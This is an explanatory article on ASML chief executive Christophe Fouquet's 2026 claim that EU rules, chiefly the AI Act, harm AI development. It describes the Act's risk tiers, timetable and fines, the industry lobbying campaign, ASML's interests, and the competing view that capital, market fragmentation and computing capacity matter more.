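# ASML chief Christophe Fouquet's claim that EU rules harm AI development

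## What Fouquet said and which rules were at issue

Christophe Fouquet is the president and chief executive of ASML, a Dutch company that builds the machines chipmakers use to print circuits onto silicon. In May 2026 he told Politico that Europe's rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are too strict, that they harm the development of AI, and that Europe risks losing its entrepreneurial potential. The main law behind the complaint is the AI Act, a 2024 European Union regulation that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. Its heaviest duties had not yet taken effect when he spoke, and the EU's institutions were negotiating that month over whether to postpone them. On 23 May, *AI and the Regulatory Superpower* (2026), a column in the American conservative magazine National Review, opened with his remarks.

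### ASML and its chief executive

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the wavelength used by the previous generation. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, the machines make this light by using a laser to flatten a droplet of molten tin and then vaporise it into a glowing plasma, 50,000 times a second.

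Only ASML sells EUV machines, which are needed to print the most advanced AI chips. The large makers of logic and memory chips (TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel) are all ASML customers. The AI boom has therefore been very good for the company. In April 2026, RTÉ reported that ASML had raised its revenue forecast for the year to between €36 billion and €40 billion, and in July ASML raised it again. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin) describes a plan to increase ASML's capacity by 30% in each of the next two years.

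Fouquet is French, was born in 1973 and trained as a physicist in Grenoble. He joined ASML in 2008. According to the European Round Table for Industry's *Christophe Fouquet* page, he ran the EUV business from 2018 to 2022, when the technology went from a difficult prototype to factory equipment, and became chief executive in 2024. The Round Table is a club of heads of large European companies and one of several channels through which he reaches politicians. On 5 May 2026 he and six other chief executives published an opinion piece calling for simpler digital rules. Sterling noted in *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* that it followed a meeting with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September the French president and the Dutch prime minister toured ASML's headquarters together. IO+'s *Macron tours ASML as Europe chases chip sovereignty* (2026)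 covered the visit as part of a push for a stronger European chip and AI industry.

Brussels listens to Fouquet because ASML is the most valuable listed company in Europe and has a role in the AI supply chain that neither the United States nor China can do without. European officials who worry about dependence on foreign technology can point to few other European companies in that position. Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, researchers at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, call this kind of position "sovereignty through indispensability".

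However, Fouquet's authority on chips does not automatically extend to the effects of AI law. Little of what ASML sells falls under that law, and its customers are mostly in Asia and the United States. Fouquet puts Europe's share of the company's 2025 revenue of more than €32 billion at less than 1%, a figure that Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* repeats. He does have a stake in the question, because more AI firms and data centres in Europe would increase demand there for chips. In September 2025 ASML also invested €1.3 billion in the French AI model developer Mistral AI, which has duties under the AI Act today, and became its largest shareholder. This doesn't make Fouquet wrong, but he speaks as an investor and supplier who follows European AI closely and has not had to take a product through the Act's procedures.

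### The claim

Fouquet made three claims to Politico that need different kinds of support. The claim that the rules are too strict is a judgement. Evidence can inform it but not settle it, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much the protection is worth. The claim that the rules harm AI development is causal, meaning that European firms would now be building more or better AI if the rules were lighter. His remark about entrepreneurial potential is a warning that founders may go elsewhere or never start. Evidence can bear directly on the causal claim and, in time, on the warning.

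Fouquet called on the EU to scrap or revamp the AI Act in a separate interview with Toby Sterling of Reuters, given at a technology event in Antwerp and published on 20 May. He said people like the European market, "but they are usually scared about the amount of regulation" and by how complex it is to do anything. He feared that red tape would leave Europe behind as industry adopts AI. This differs from his concern about AI development, since a country can be good at one and poor at the other. The AI Act also places separate duties on those who build AI and those who use it.

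Fouquet's criticism of the EU extends beyond AI law. When the Commission proposed measures for Europe's technological independence in June, he welcomed most of them but objected to officials steering the "strategic projects" that would be eligible for state aid. In *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'*, Sterling quoted him warning of "over-complication and bureaucracy".

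### Which laws "EU rules" may cover

Business complaints about EU rules on AI often cover several laws at once. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with data about identifiable people, including personal data in the material developers use to train models. The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products, from cars to factory machines, a right to the data those products generate and makes it easier to switch between cloud services. The Digital Markets Act restrains a handful of very large platform companies, including Google, Apple and Meta, from using their position to shut out rivals.

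These laws overlap. Luxinnovation's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from Luxembourg's innovation agency, presents the AI Act as building on the principles of the GDPR. A firm that trains a hiring tool on old job applications has to satisfy both. A founder who says "the AI rules" slowed a product down may be describing a data protection problem. But Fouquet spoke to Politico about AI rules and to Reuters about the AI Act by name, so the AI Act is the first law to test his claim against.

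### How the AI Act works

The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, Parliament and the member states adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most governments had until then relied on ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Under Article 1, reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the law is meant both to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI across a single market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. In those terms, Fouquet's complaint is that the law defeats the first purpose.

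The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their own work. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and a supermarket chain that buys the software is a deployer. The Act applies to companies with customers in the EU, wherever they have their head office. It therefore covers a Californian firm that sells such software in the EU, and would still cover a Munich firm that moved to Texas but kept its European customers.

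The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025) explains that the Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk and for general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

**Banned practices.** Article 5 forbids a short list of uses outright. In May 2026 there were eight:

- manipulating people with techniques that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm;
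- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime;
- scraping faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases;
- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as religion or sexual orientation;
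- live facial recognition by police in public places, outside narrow exceptions.

It is not always obvious whether a product falls under one of these prohibitions. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission has published non-binding guidelines to help with it.

**High-risk systems** carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can become high-risk in two ways, the first of which is its use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. Only particular uses within each area count, so a bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk but a chatbot that gives its opening hours is not. A listed system is also exempt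 if its provider shows that it does only a narrow or preparatory task and so poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles individuals.

The other way for AI to be high-risk is to be part of a regulated product. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, which cover machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other products. AI is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product already needs an outside body's approval. Annex I also includes cars and aircraft, but the Act applies to them mainly through the separate laws for those industries.

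In outline, the seller of the applicant-ranking software would have to set up a process for finding and reducing risks and keep it running for as long as the product is on sale. It would have to examine its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to check the system, build in automatic logs, and give buyers instructions. It would also have to design the product so that a person can oversee and overrule it, and test it for accuracy and security. It would need a quality management system, which may be the least familiar requirement for a company of ten people. The system would then need a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this check itself. The seller would also have to sign a declaration, register the system in an EU database and, once the product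 is on sale, report serious incidents.

The supermarket chain has less to do. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep the logs and tell workers and applicants that it is using AI. Public bodies, along with firms that score credit or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system.

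**Transparency duties.** Article 50 imposes lighter duties. People should know when they are talking to a machine. Generators of images, sound, video and text must mark their output so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

General-purpose AI models, such as those of Mistral or OpenAI, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission set a rough threshold for such models of 10²³ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, in training. Providers must document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Those who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

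A second tier of rules applies to the most capable models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first figure, poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties.

**Everything else.** Most software that uses AI (spam filters, stock forecasts, video games, tools that find faults on a production line) falls into none of these groups and carries no special duties. The only general requirement that applied to it in May 2026 was that firms ensure their staff understand the AI they work with.

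The Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts the research, testing and development of any AI before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This matters for Fouquet's claim about AI development, because no one in Europe needs permission to train a model or build a prototype. The rules apply when the AI is sold or first used. They still burden laboratory work indirectly, because some duties, such as checks on training data, are hard to meet at that point if developers kept no records along the way.

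National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, according to Portugal Global's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*. Some governments missed the deadline. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

The highest fine, for a banned practice, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and giving authorities false information up to €7.5 million or 1%. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million that breached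 a high-risk duty would face at most €60,000. A separate clause caps fines for model providers at €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher. Small firms therefore do not face the large fines that people often cite when complaining about the Act on their behalf. Compliance costs, or an order to take their only product off the market, are a greater threat to them.

### What applied in May 2026

Lawmakers phased the Act in over three years. The table gives the starting dates in the 2024 text, which were still the law when Fouquet spoke.

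| Part of the AI Act | Starting date | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices; staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | In force; national fines for banned practices possible since August 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | In force for new models; older models had until August 2027; no Commission fines before August 2026 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Not yet in force |
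| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Not yet in force |

The high-risk rules, the part of the law that businesses complain about most, had not taken effect by May 2026. No authority had inspected a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system under them, and no company had paid a fine for breaking them. Any harm they had done by then came from businesses expecting and preparing for them.

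Rules can harm companies before they take effect. A company that started work on a diagnostic device in 2024, planning to sell it in 2028, would design it for the rules due to apply in 2028. Firms hire lawyers and write documentation before a deadline, and an investor who values a start-up on its sales five years ahead will consider the duties it is going to face. Evidence of this harm would therefore be found in early spending, cancelled launches and investors' decisions. Any fall in the number of European AI start-ups in 2023 or 2024 cannot have come from the cost of meeting high-risk duties already in force, because none were in force then.

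Late technical standards also made it harder to prepare. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into something an engineer can test, and a provider that follows the official ones can presume that it complies. The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were due to deliver them by August 2025 but did not. The European Commission conceded on its *Scope and objectives* page that the delay put the August 2026 start in jeopardy, and it asked for more time. A firm getting ready in the spring of 2026 therefore had a legal deadline a few months away, no finished standard to work to, and a fair chance that the deadline would move. It risked spending money too early or on the wrong things if it prepared, and being unready if it waited and lawmakers kept the date. This record supports the complaint about uncertainty, which calls for finished standards, better than the complaint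 about strictness, which calls for lighter duties.

Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in May to extend the timetable for the high-risk duties, according to the FII Institute. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, took effect in July, days before those duties would have begun.

That leaves the rules already in force, which were the bans and the model duties. The bans rule out some products altogether, such as social-scoring systems, which few European founders have said they want to build. For most firms, the burden is checking that they comply. The model duties are more likely to be harming AI development now, in the narrow sense of training new models. They apply to a small number of companies, of which Mistral is the best-known European one, and its American competitors face the same duties when they sell in the EU.

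## The case that the rules drive AI away

Fouquet set out his view most fully in an opinion piece he signed in May 2026 with the heads of Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. It ran in newspapers in eight countries, from Les Echos in France to Wyborcza in Poland, and ASML (2026) published the English text. The seven companies have a combined revenue of €417 billion and account for more than 957,000 jobs. Only Mistral's main business is general-purpose AI models. The others make aircraft, telecoms equipment, business software and industrial machinery, so AI law affects them mostly through the AI they put into their products or use in their work.

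### What the chief executives argue

They argue that the past two decades were about building the digital world, and that the next phase will be about applying digital technology to industry and infrastructure. They think Europe has the people and the technology to lead in this, but often fails to turn them into large-scale business. They blame this partly on fragmented markets and subsidised foreign rivals, and partly on "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping rules". They complain that Europe is still debating regulation more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, while others have moved on to robots and other physical systems.

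The seven executives want Europe to stop regulating "ahead of innovation" and to shape standards by building and deploying. The history of the AI Act partly supports them. The Commission proposed the Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A detailed requirement written before the product exists may call for the wrong test or document, and correcting it means amending a law. The companies would rather build first and let engineers write down what worked, but people would then encounter the products before the safeguards existed. The executives do not discuss what should happen to anyone harmed in the meantime.

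They also want digital rules to act as "agile guardrails" in place of "rigid, detailed requirements". For a company that sells hiring software, this might mean a duty not to discriminate, by whatever method it chooses, instead of a list of documents to keep. An engineer with a new method would welcome that, but a small company might not, because a company that follows a detailed rule at least knows when it has done enough. The Act's high-risk requirements are already fairly general. The technical standards were going to supply the detail, and their absence is one of industry's main complaints. The campaign has therefore asked for both less detail and more certainty, which are hard to get from the same reform.

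The executives never name the AI Act. Their most concrete request on digital rules is for the contractual freedom to pool data and protect intellectual property, which concerns the Data Act more than the AI Act. Many of their other demands fall outside technology law, including a single European market for savings and investment, public support for flagship projects, and competition rules that make mergers easier.

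Telecoms companies have argued for years that mergers should be easier. The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* gives their usual comparison between Europe's hundred or more operators, which average five million customers each, and China's, which average 450 million. Easier mergers would also make complex rules less of a burden, because a larger company can spread the cost of compliance over more sales, but customers would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

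### The campaign since 2025

The opinion piece came fifteen months into a campaign that began at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Some 60 companies launched the EU AI Champions Initiative there, led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. Their aims included a major simplification of regulation, according to Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off*. In March, van Gerven (2025) reported in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*, Fouquet told The Economist that Europe's champions might leave if they did not get the support they needed. He was mainly discussing American pressure on Europe, not AI law.

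On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative published an open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners under the heading "Stop the Clock". The signatories urged the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act before its key obligations took effect. The pause would cover the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, and the duties on general-purpose models, due in a month. Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, counted 49 signatories at publication, and the initiative now lists 58. Fouquet, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Guillaume Faury of Airbus all signed, as did the heads of Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the supermarket chain Carrefour, and an executive of the sugar producer Südzucker.

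This complaint was milder than the one Fouquet made ten months later, when he told Reuters that the EU should scrap or revamp the Act. The signatories counted "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and agreed that AI must be regulated, so long as the regulation was simple and practical. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* pointed out that they objected to unclear rules and unfinished guidance, not to the law's principles. The code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, had still not come out.

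Dozens of start-ups, including the AI video company Synthesia and the coding-tool company Lovable, had also called for a pause in their own letter a few days before the July one, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The Commission did not agree to a pause at first. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that it was not offering a general grace period, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule that August.

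In October 2025 ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, also criticised the EU for overregulating AI, as Politico reported in *Dutch chips star exec slams EU for overregulating AI* (Haeck, 2025). When Fouquet spoke to Politico in May 2026, in a separate interview from the one with Reuters, he was restating a position that ASML's management had already taken in public.

The seven chief executives met von der Leyen in late April 2026, the week before their opinion piece appeared, according to Ericsson's *European tech creators issue wake-up call on digital competitiveness* (2026). They call themselves the European Tech Creators and now have a standing dialogue with her, which watchdog groups have criticized. On 7 May the EU's institutions provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk duties by 16 months. The Next Web notes that Germany had been pushing for lighter rules independently,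 so the executives' campaign may not have caused the delay.

The agreement did not satisfy Fouquet. His Reuters interview was published thirteen days later, and in June he told reporters in Brussels, "You cannot make very complex policies and then say we're going to simplify." He has a point even if the simplification is good. A company that paid lawyers to explain the original law has to pay them again to explain the amendments, and it may end up having spent more than a competitor that ignored the law until the last moment.

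Mensch warned reporters that "in two years, it might already be too late". He was talking about Europe's pace in general, and thought that a new Commission proposal on cloud computing and AI went in the right direction but too slowly. His argument for moving faster supports a lighter AI Act only if the Act slows European developers down.

### Four ways the rules could do harm

The campaigners often fail to distinguish between several ways a law could hold back AI: the fixed cost of compliance, uncertainty about what the law requires, overlap with product law, and founders' choice of where to start their companies. Each would leave different evidence and call for a different remedy.

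Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of any size. Suppose it costs €200,000 to set up a quality management system and write the technical documentation. That is 10% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €2 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of €2 billion. Hugo Weber, who runs corporate affairs at the French e-commerce software maker Mirakl, made a similar argument to Sifted. He said that national regulators interpret the Act differently, which makes it more expensive to comply across all 27 member states, and that Mirakl has less money to spend than the largest technology companies.

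If the fixed costs of complying with the AI Act are driving AI away, small companies should be spending a far larger share of their revenue on compliance than large ones. New companies should also become rarer in hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses, and large companies should gain market share there. Start-ups that make video games or spam filters should carry on as before, since the Act imposes almost no obligations on them. If the number of start-ups falls at the same rate in high-risk and low-risk uses, the Act's fixed costs are probably not the reason.

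Uncertainty about the rules can delay products even when compliance turns out to be cheap, because a company may wait until it knows what the rules require. In SiliconANGLE (2025), Patrick Van Eecke of the law firm Cooley called the Act a classic example of regulation that neglects "the most important thing for industry, which is certainty". Weber gave the example of the line between provider and deployer. A company that substantially modifies an AI system becomes its provider and takes on the heavier duties, but he complained that no one could define a substantial modification. A retailer that adapts a bought-in hiring tool may therefore not know which duties it has.

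This kind of harm should be temporary. Investment and product launches should dip as a deadline approaches and recover once the standards and guidelines appear, even if the duties stay the same. American companies face the same unknowns when they sell in the EU, so they should also be holding products back from Europe. A postponement should help only if someone uses the time to finish the standards. Otherwise companies wait longer, and those that prepared early have wasted some of their effort.

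Manufacturers also face overlapping rules. A company that makes a medical scanner with AI to detect tumours already has to manage risks, write technical documentation and get an outside body's approval under the EU's medical device law. The AI Act adds its own requirements on risk management and documentation. Doing the same work twice costs money and adds very little protection for patients, so even supporters of the Act's aims have reason to take this complaint seriously. The Act does let manufacturers combine the two sets of paperwork, so the size of the problem depends on how much extra work remains after they do.

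Neither the July letter nor the opinion piece names the product laws that the signatories had in mind, and the argument is stronger for some signatories than for others. Philips has a direct interest in it because it makes medical scanners. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz have a weaker case, at least for their main products, because the Act applies to aircraft and cars mainly through those industries' own laws.

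If overlapping rules cause the harm, the extra costs should fall on established manufacturers and start-ups that make regulated products, but not on a company that sells scheduling software to offices. AI features would reach European machines late or not at all. Few companies would move abroad because of this, since factories are hard to move and anything sold in the EU has to meet the same rules wherever it is made.

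Fouquet's warning about entrepreneurial potential mostly concerns people who have not yet started a company. The simplest version of the argument is that founders will go elsewhere to escape the rules, but the Act still applies to them unless they also give up their European customers.

A stronger version of the argument is that the rules put European start-ups at a disadvantage because most start-ups find their first customers close to home. A founder in Lyon who sells a high-risk product would have to comply before the first sale, while a founder in California could grow for years on American customers and pay for European compliance later, out of a much larger revenue. An investor who notices this may prefer the Californian company or advise the founder in Lyon to move. Founders who overestimate what the Act requires could also leave, even though it would have cost them nothing. In that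 case, prominent executives who call the rules stifling may be making the problem worse.

One test is whether European founders of AI companies have become more likely to move since the EU adopted the law, and whether the same is true of founders whose software the law barely affects. If the rules are driving start-ups away, nearby non-EU countries such as Britain and Switzerland should also have gained some from the EU. Surveys in which founders say that regulation worries them are weaker evidence, because founders can say this without planning to move.

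The comparison with other software founders is important because ambitious Europeans were moving to California long before anyone proposed an AI law. Dassen himself suggested a reason when, speaking about Brainport, the technology region around Eindhoven, he attributed Silicon Valley's strength to the fact that "all of the technology play is just there", according to IO+. He was describing a place with so many technology companies that nobody's career depends on one of them. That attraction would remain if the EU repealed the AI Act.

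### ASML's interests

ASML stands to gain if European AI companies do well, particularly Mistral. ASML (2025) announced on 9 September 2025 that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral for about 11% of the company. The two firms agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. Dassen joined Mistral's Strategic Committee, which gives ASML an advisory role in Mistral's strategy and technology decisions. He criticized the EU's AI rules a month later.

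General Catalyst, which leads the group behind the July letter, was also an investor in Mistral, which would have benefited from the pause. École Polytechnique (2025), where Mensch studied, names it among the existing shareholders that took part in the same funding round. It is less clear whether Fouquet had a similar interest when he signed, because ASML announced its investment two months later. He may have held the view before the two companies discussed a deal, or they may already have been in talks.

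In December 2026, at a Paris summit of the European Tech Creators, ASML and Mistral pledged to develop computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models. BMW joined the group's original seven companies at the summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* also lists joint projects in chip design, aircraft and vehicle testing. These are pledges from companies large enough to absorb the cost of compliance, so they are weak evidence about whether the rules deter start-ups.

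ASML's €1.3 billion stake in Mistral is small beside the rest of its business, equal to about 4% of its 2025 revenue. Its European sales are tiny by every account, though the figures vary. IO+ reported that a Dutch minister, citing ASML, put them at less than 3% of the total. The Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*, based on a June 2026 interview with Fouquet, gives about 1%, against about 80% in Asia. DCD's *ASML's revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* quotes the company as having sold "absolutely nothing" in the region that year. With so few buyers in Europe, a single order can shift the percentage.

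European AI rules therefore have almost no direct effect on what ASML sells today. Its interest is longer-term. Fouquet told the Financial Times that the company was "exposed" because it would naturally want to be close to its customers, and a larger European AI industry might bring more of them to Europe.

These interests do not show whether the argument is right. If a ten-person company has to spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance, that is true no matter who points it out. People with a stake in a question are also often well informed about it. Mensch, for example, is well placed to know what the duties on general-purpose models cost, because Mistral has to meet them.

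But executives with these interests would probably complain whether the rules were ruinous or merely annoying, so their complaints are weak evidence of which they are. Concessions against their own side are stronger evidence. Weber told Sifted that Mirakl was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", even though its chief executive had signed the letter asking for a pause. This makes Weber's two specific objections, about definitions and national differences, easier to believe. It also suggests that Mirakl could have accepted a much smaller change than the letter proposed. Decisions that cost a company money, such as cancelling a product or moving its head office, would be better evidence than anything its executives say.

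Fouquet blames AI law for only part of the problem. In an interview with the Financial Times, he warned against regulations that drive promising companies abroad and named the EU's AI rules as an obstacle to his own business. He also named access to capital and slow permits, which the AI Act does not affect. He said that planning rules and slow permits stretch the construction of a European factory to roughly four years, and that ASML also needs to recruit and train more people and enlarge its network of suppliers if it is to grow.

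## The case that Europe's main obstacles lie elsewhere

Some analysts think Europe would trail the United States and China in AI even if it repealed the AI Act. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) blames too little investment, a market split along national lines and dependence on foreign computing infrastructure. Csernatoni thinks these hold Europe back "far more than regulations do" but does not measure the effect of the rules, so the ranking is a judgement. Even if the rules do some harm, the argument holds as long as the other obstacles are large enough that lighter rules would change little.

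### The Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission in September 2024, and both sides of the argument over EU rules quote it. According to the report, EU companies attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. American developers had produced 73% of foundation models (large models that others build on) since 2017, and Chinese developers 15%. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European.

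The other half is about regulation. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Csernatoni, who opposes deregulation, acknowledges that Draghi traced Europe's weakness largely to "inconsistent, restrictive regulation". If national authorities apply the rules inconsistently, the remedy is one set of rules for the whole EU, which may mean more EU law, whereas rules that are too restrictive need to be loosened. Fouquet's complaint in May was mostly about restrictive rules. Draghi's report supports him on that, but not on the idea that the AI rules are the main problem.

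### Late-stage capital

Start-ups raise money in rounds. Early rounds pay for building a prototype and finding a few customers, and later rounds pay for expansion or, in AI, for large amounts of computing. A venture fund spreads its money over many companies, so a €200 million fund can put €5 million into a start-up but cannot lead a €300 million round.

The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (November 2025) found that EU investors provide most of the money when an EU AI start-up raises less than €10 million. In deals above €25 million their share falls to 26%, and most late-stage money comes from American and British investors. The AI Act does not easily explain this pattern. Its duties apply to a product regardless of who owns the company, so a legal risk that deters a fund in Munich should also deter one in Boston. However, the figures leave out any deals that the rules prevented.

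According to the same study, American venture capital totalled €1.33 trillion between 2020 and 2025, and 34% of it went to AI. European venture capital totalled €252 billion, and 18% of it went to AI. That is roughly €452 billion for AI in America and €45 billion in Europe. If Europe had put 34% of its venture capital into AI, the total would have been about €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. Most of the gap therefore reflects a shortage of venture capital for companies of every kind, which a law on AI cannot have caused.

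The AI Act could have contributed to the rest of the gap, which comes from the smaller share of European venture capital going to AI. But AI companies need unusually large funding rounds, so a continent short of large funds would have a low AI share under any law. Established European companies also supply only 15% of the venture capital for AI, compared with 25% of all venture capital invested in the EU. ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral was an exception.

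For 2025, the main international comparisons are the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They use different commercial databases, and their figures differ most for Britain.

| Money going into AI companies | United States | EU or Europe | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, 2025 (OECD) | $194bn | $15.8bn (EU) | $13.9bn | $13.8bn |
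| Private investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9bn | $20.9bn (Europe) | $12.4bn | $5.9bn |
| Change in private investment since 2024 (Stanford HAI) | +160% | +7% | +32% | – |

A few very large deals account for much of the American lead in AI funding. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was almost twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year. According to the OECD, deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of AI venture capital worldwide by value. The typical European founder was not competing for deals of that size, though a company like Mistral was.

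China complicates the argument about capital, because its example suggests that something else can make up for a shortage of private money. The Next Web (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies raised less private money than Europe's, yet their best models trailed the best American one by less than three percentage points in the spring of 2026. These totals leave out state money, which is part of the explanation. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

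Start-up investment grew in both Europe and the United States in 2026, but much faster in the United States. The London venture capital firm Atomico expects European technology start-ups to raise $81 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025 and the most since 2021. American start-ups raised $450 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than three times their total for 2024. *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that American start-ups raised 3.4 times as much as European ones in 2017, and that the ratio had reached 7.4 by the end of September 2026.

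Europe was already far behind in 2017, before the AI Act was proposed and before the GDPR applied, so neither law can explain that gap. They could have helped widen it since then. But European investment was rising quickly in 2026, so any harm from the rules would have to be that investment grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

European funds are also becoming more willing to make large investments. Funds based in the EU put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025, up 83% in a year, while the number of deals fell from 438 to 392, according to S&P Global (2026). A consultant at Arthur D. Little attributed the larger deals to a maturing market with bigger companies. Founders whose companies are still small may benefit little, and Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) lists the concentration of capital among the remaining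 difficulties.

### A market split into national ones

Börje Ekholm, the outgoing chief executive of Ericsson, told reporters in June 2026, "We have allowed the market to be fully fragmented." According to The Next Web, he added that this left no company with the scale to compete. Ekholm was talking about telecoms operators, which are Ericsson's customers, but a similar problem affects AI start-ups. A company in Lyon that sells software for reading X-rays faces a different health system, language and purchasing procedures in each country. If it opens an office in Berlin, it has to learn German company law and how Germany taxes the share options it gives its engineers. Start-ups rely on options because they cannot match the salaries at large companies.

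Europe lacks an easy way for a company in one of its AI centres to hire, raise money and sell in the rest of the continent. The location of investment can be a misleading measure of this fragmentation. Ten cities, led by Paris, Stockholm and Berlin, receive more than two-thirds of the EU's AI venture capital, and the European Commission would like to see it spread more widely. But California alone received more than 75% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, so concentration evidently does not stop a country from leading.

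This obstacle also comes partly from rules, although mostly national ones. The proposed remedy, a "28th regime", would be another EU law. It would create an optional legal framework under which a company could incorporate once and follow a single set of rules in all 27 member states. Repealing the AI Act might make fragmentation worse, because member states could then write their own AI laws.

### Computing capacity and energy

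Training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months. A developer without its own chips has to rent them, usually from an American company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has about 2%, according to Csernatoni. These shares are evidence of dependence more than of scarcity, since a developer in Paris can rent an American company's chips in a European data centre. But the developer pays the supplier's profit margin, waits when chips are short, and relies on a foreign government not to interfere.

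Spending on new AI computing capacity is far lower in Europe than in the United States. By early 2025 the EU and its member states had committed €2.1 billion to the first seven "AI factories", supercomputing centres open to start-ups and researchers, and von der Leyen had announced €8 billion for such sites across Europe. Plans for larger "gigafactories" have since raised the EU's commitments to tens of billions of euros. In the United States, OpenAI and its partners planned to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029 on a single programme, Stargate. In November 2025 Google announced investments of $6.4 billion in Germany over four years and $40 billion in Texas over about two years.

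The AI Act gives Google no reason to prefer Texas, since the Act's duties depend on where a product is sold. Land, permits, grid connections and proximity to large customers are more likely reasons. Csernatoni says the United States and China lead because of state-backed investment, not looser rules. That explanation fits China better than the United States. By Csernatoni's own account, Stargate is a private venture that the US government helps mainly with permits, land and energy.

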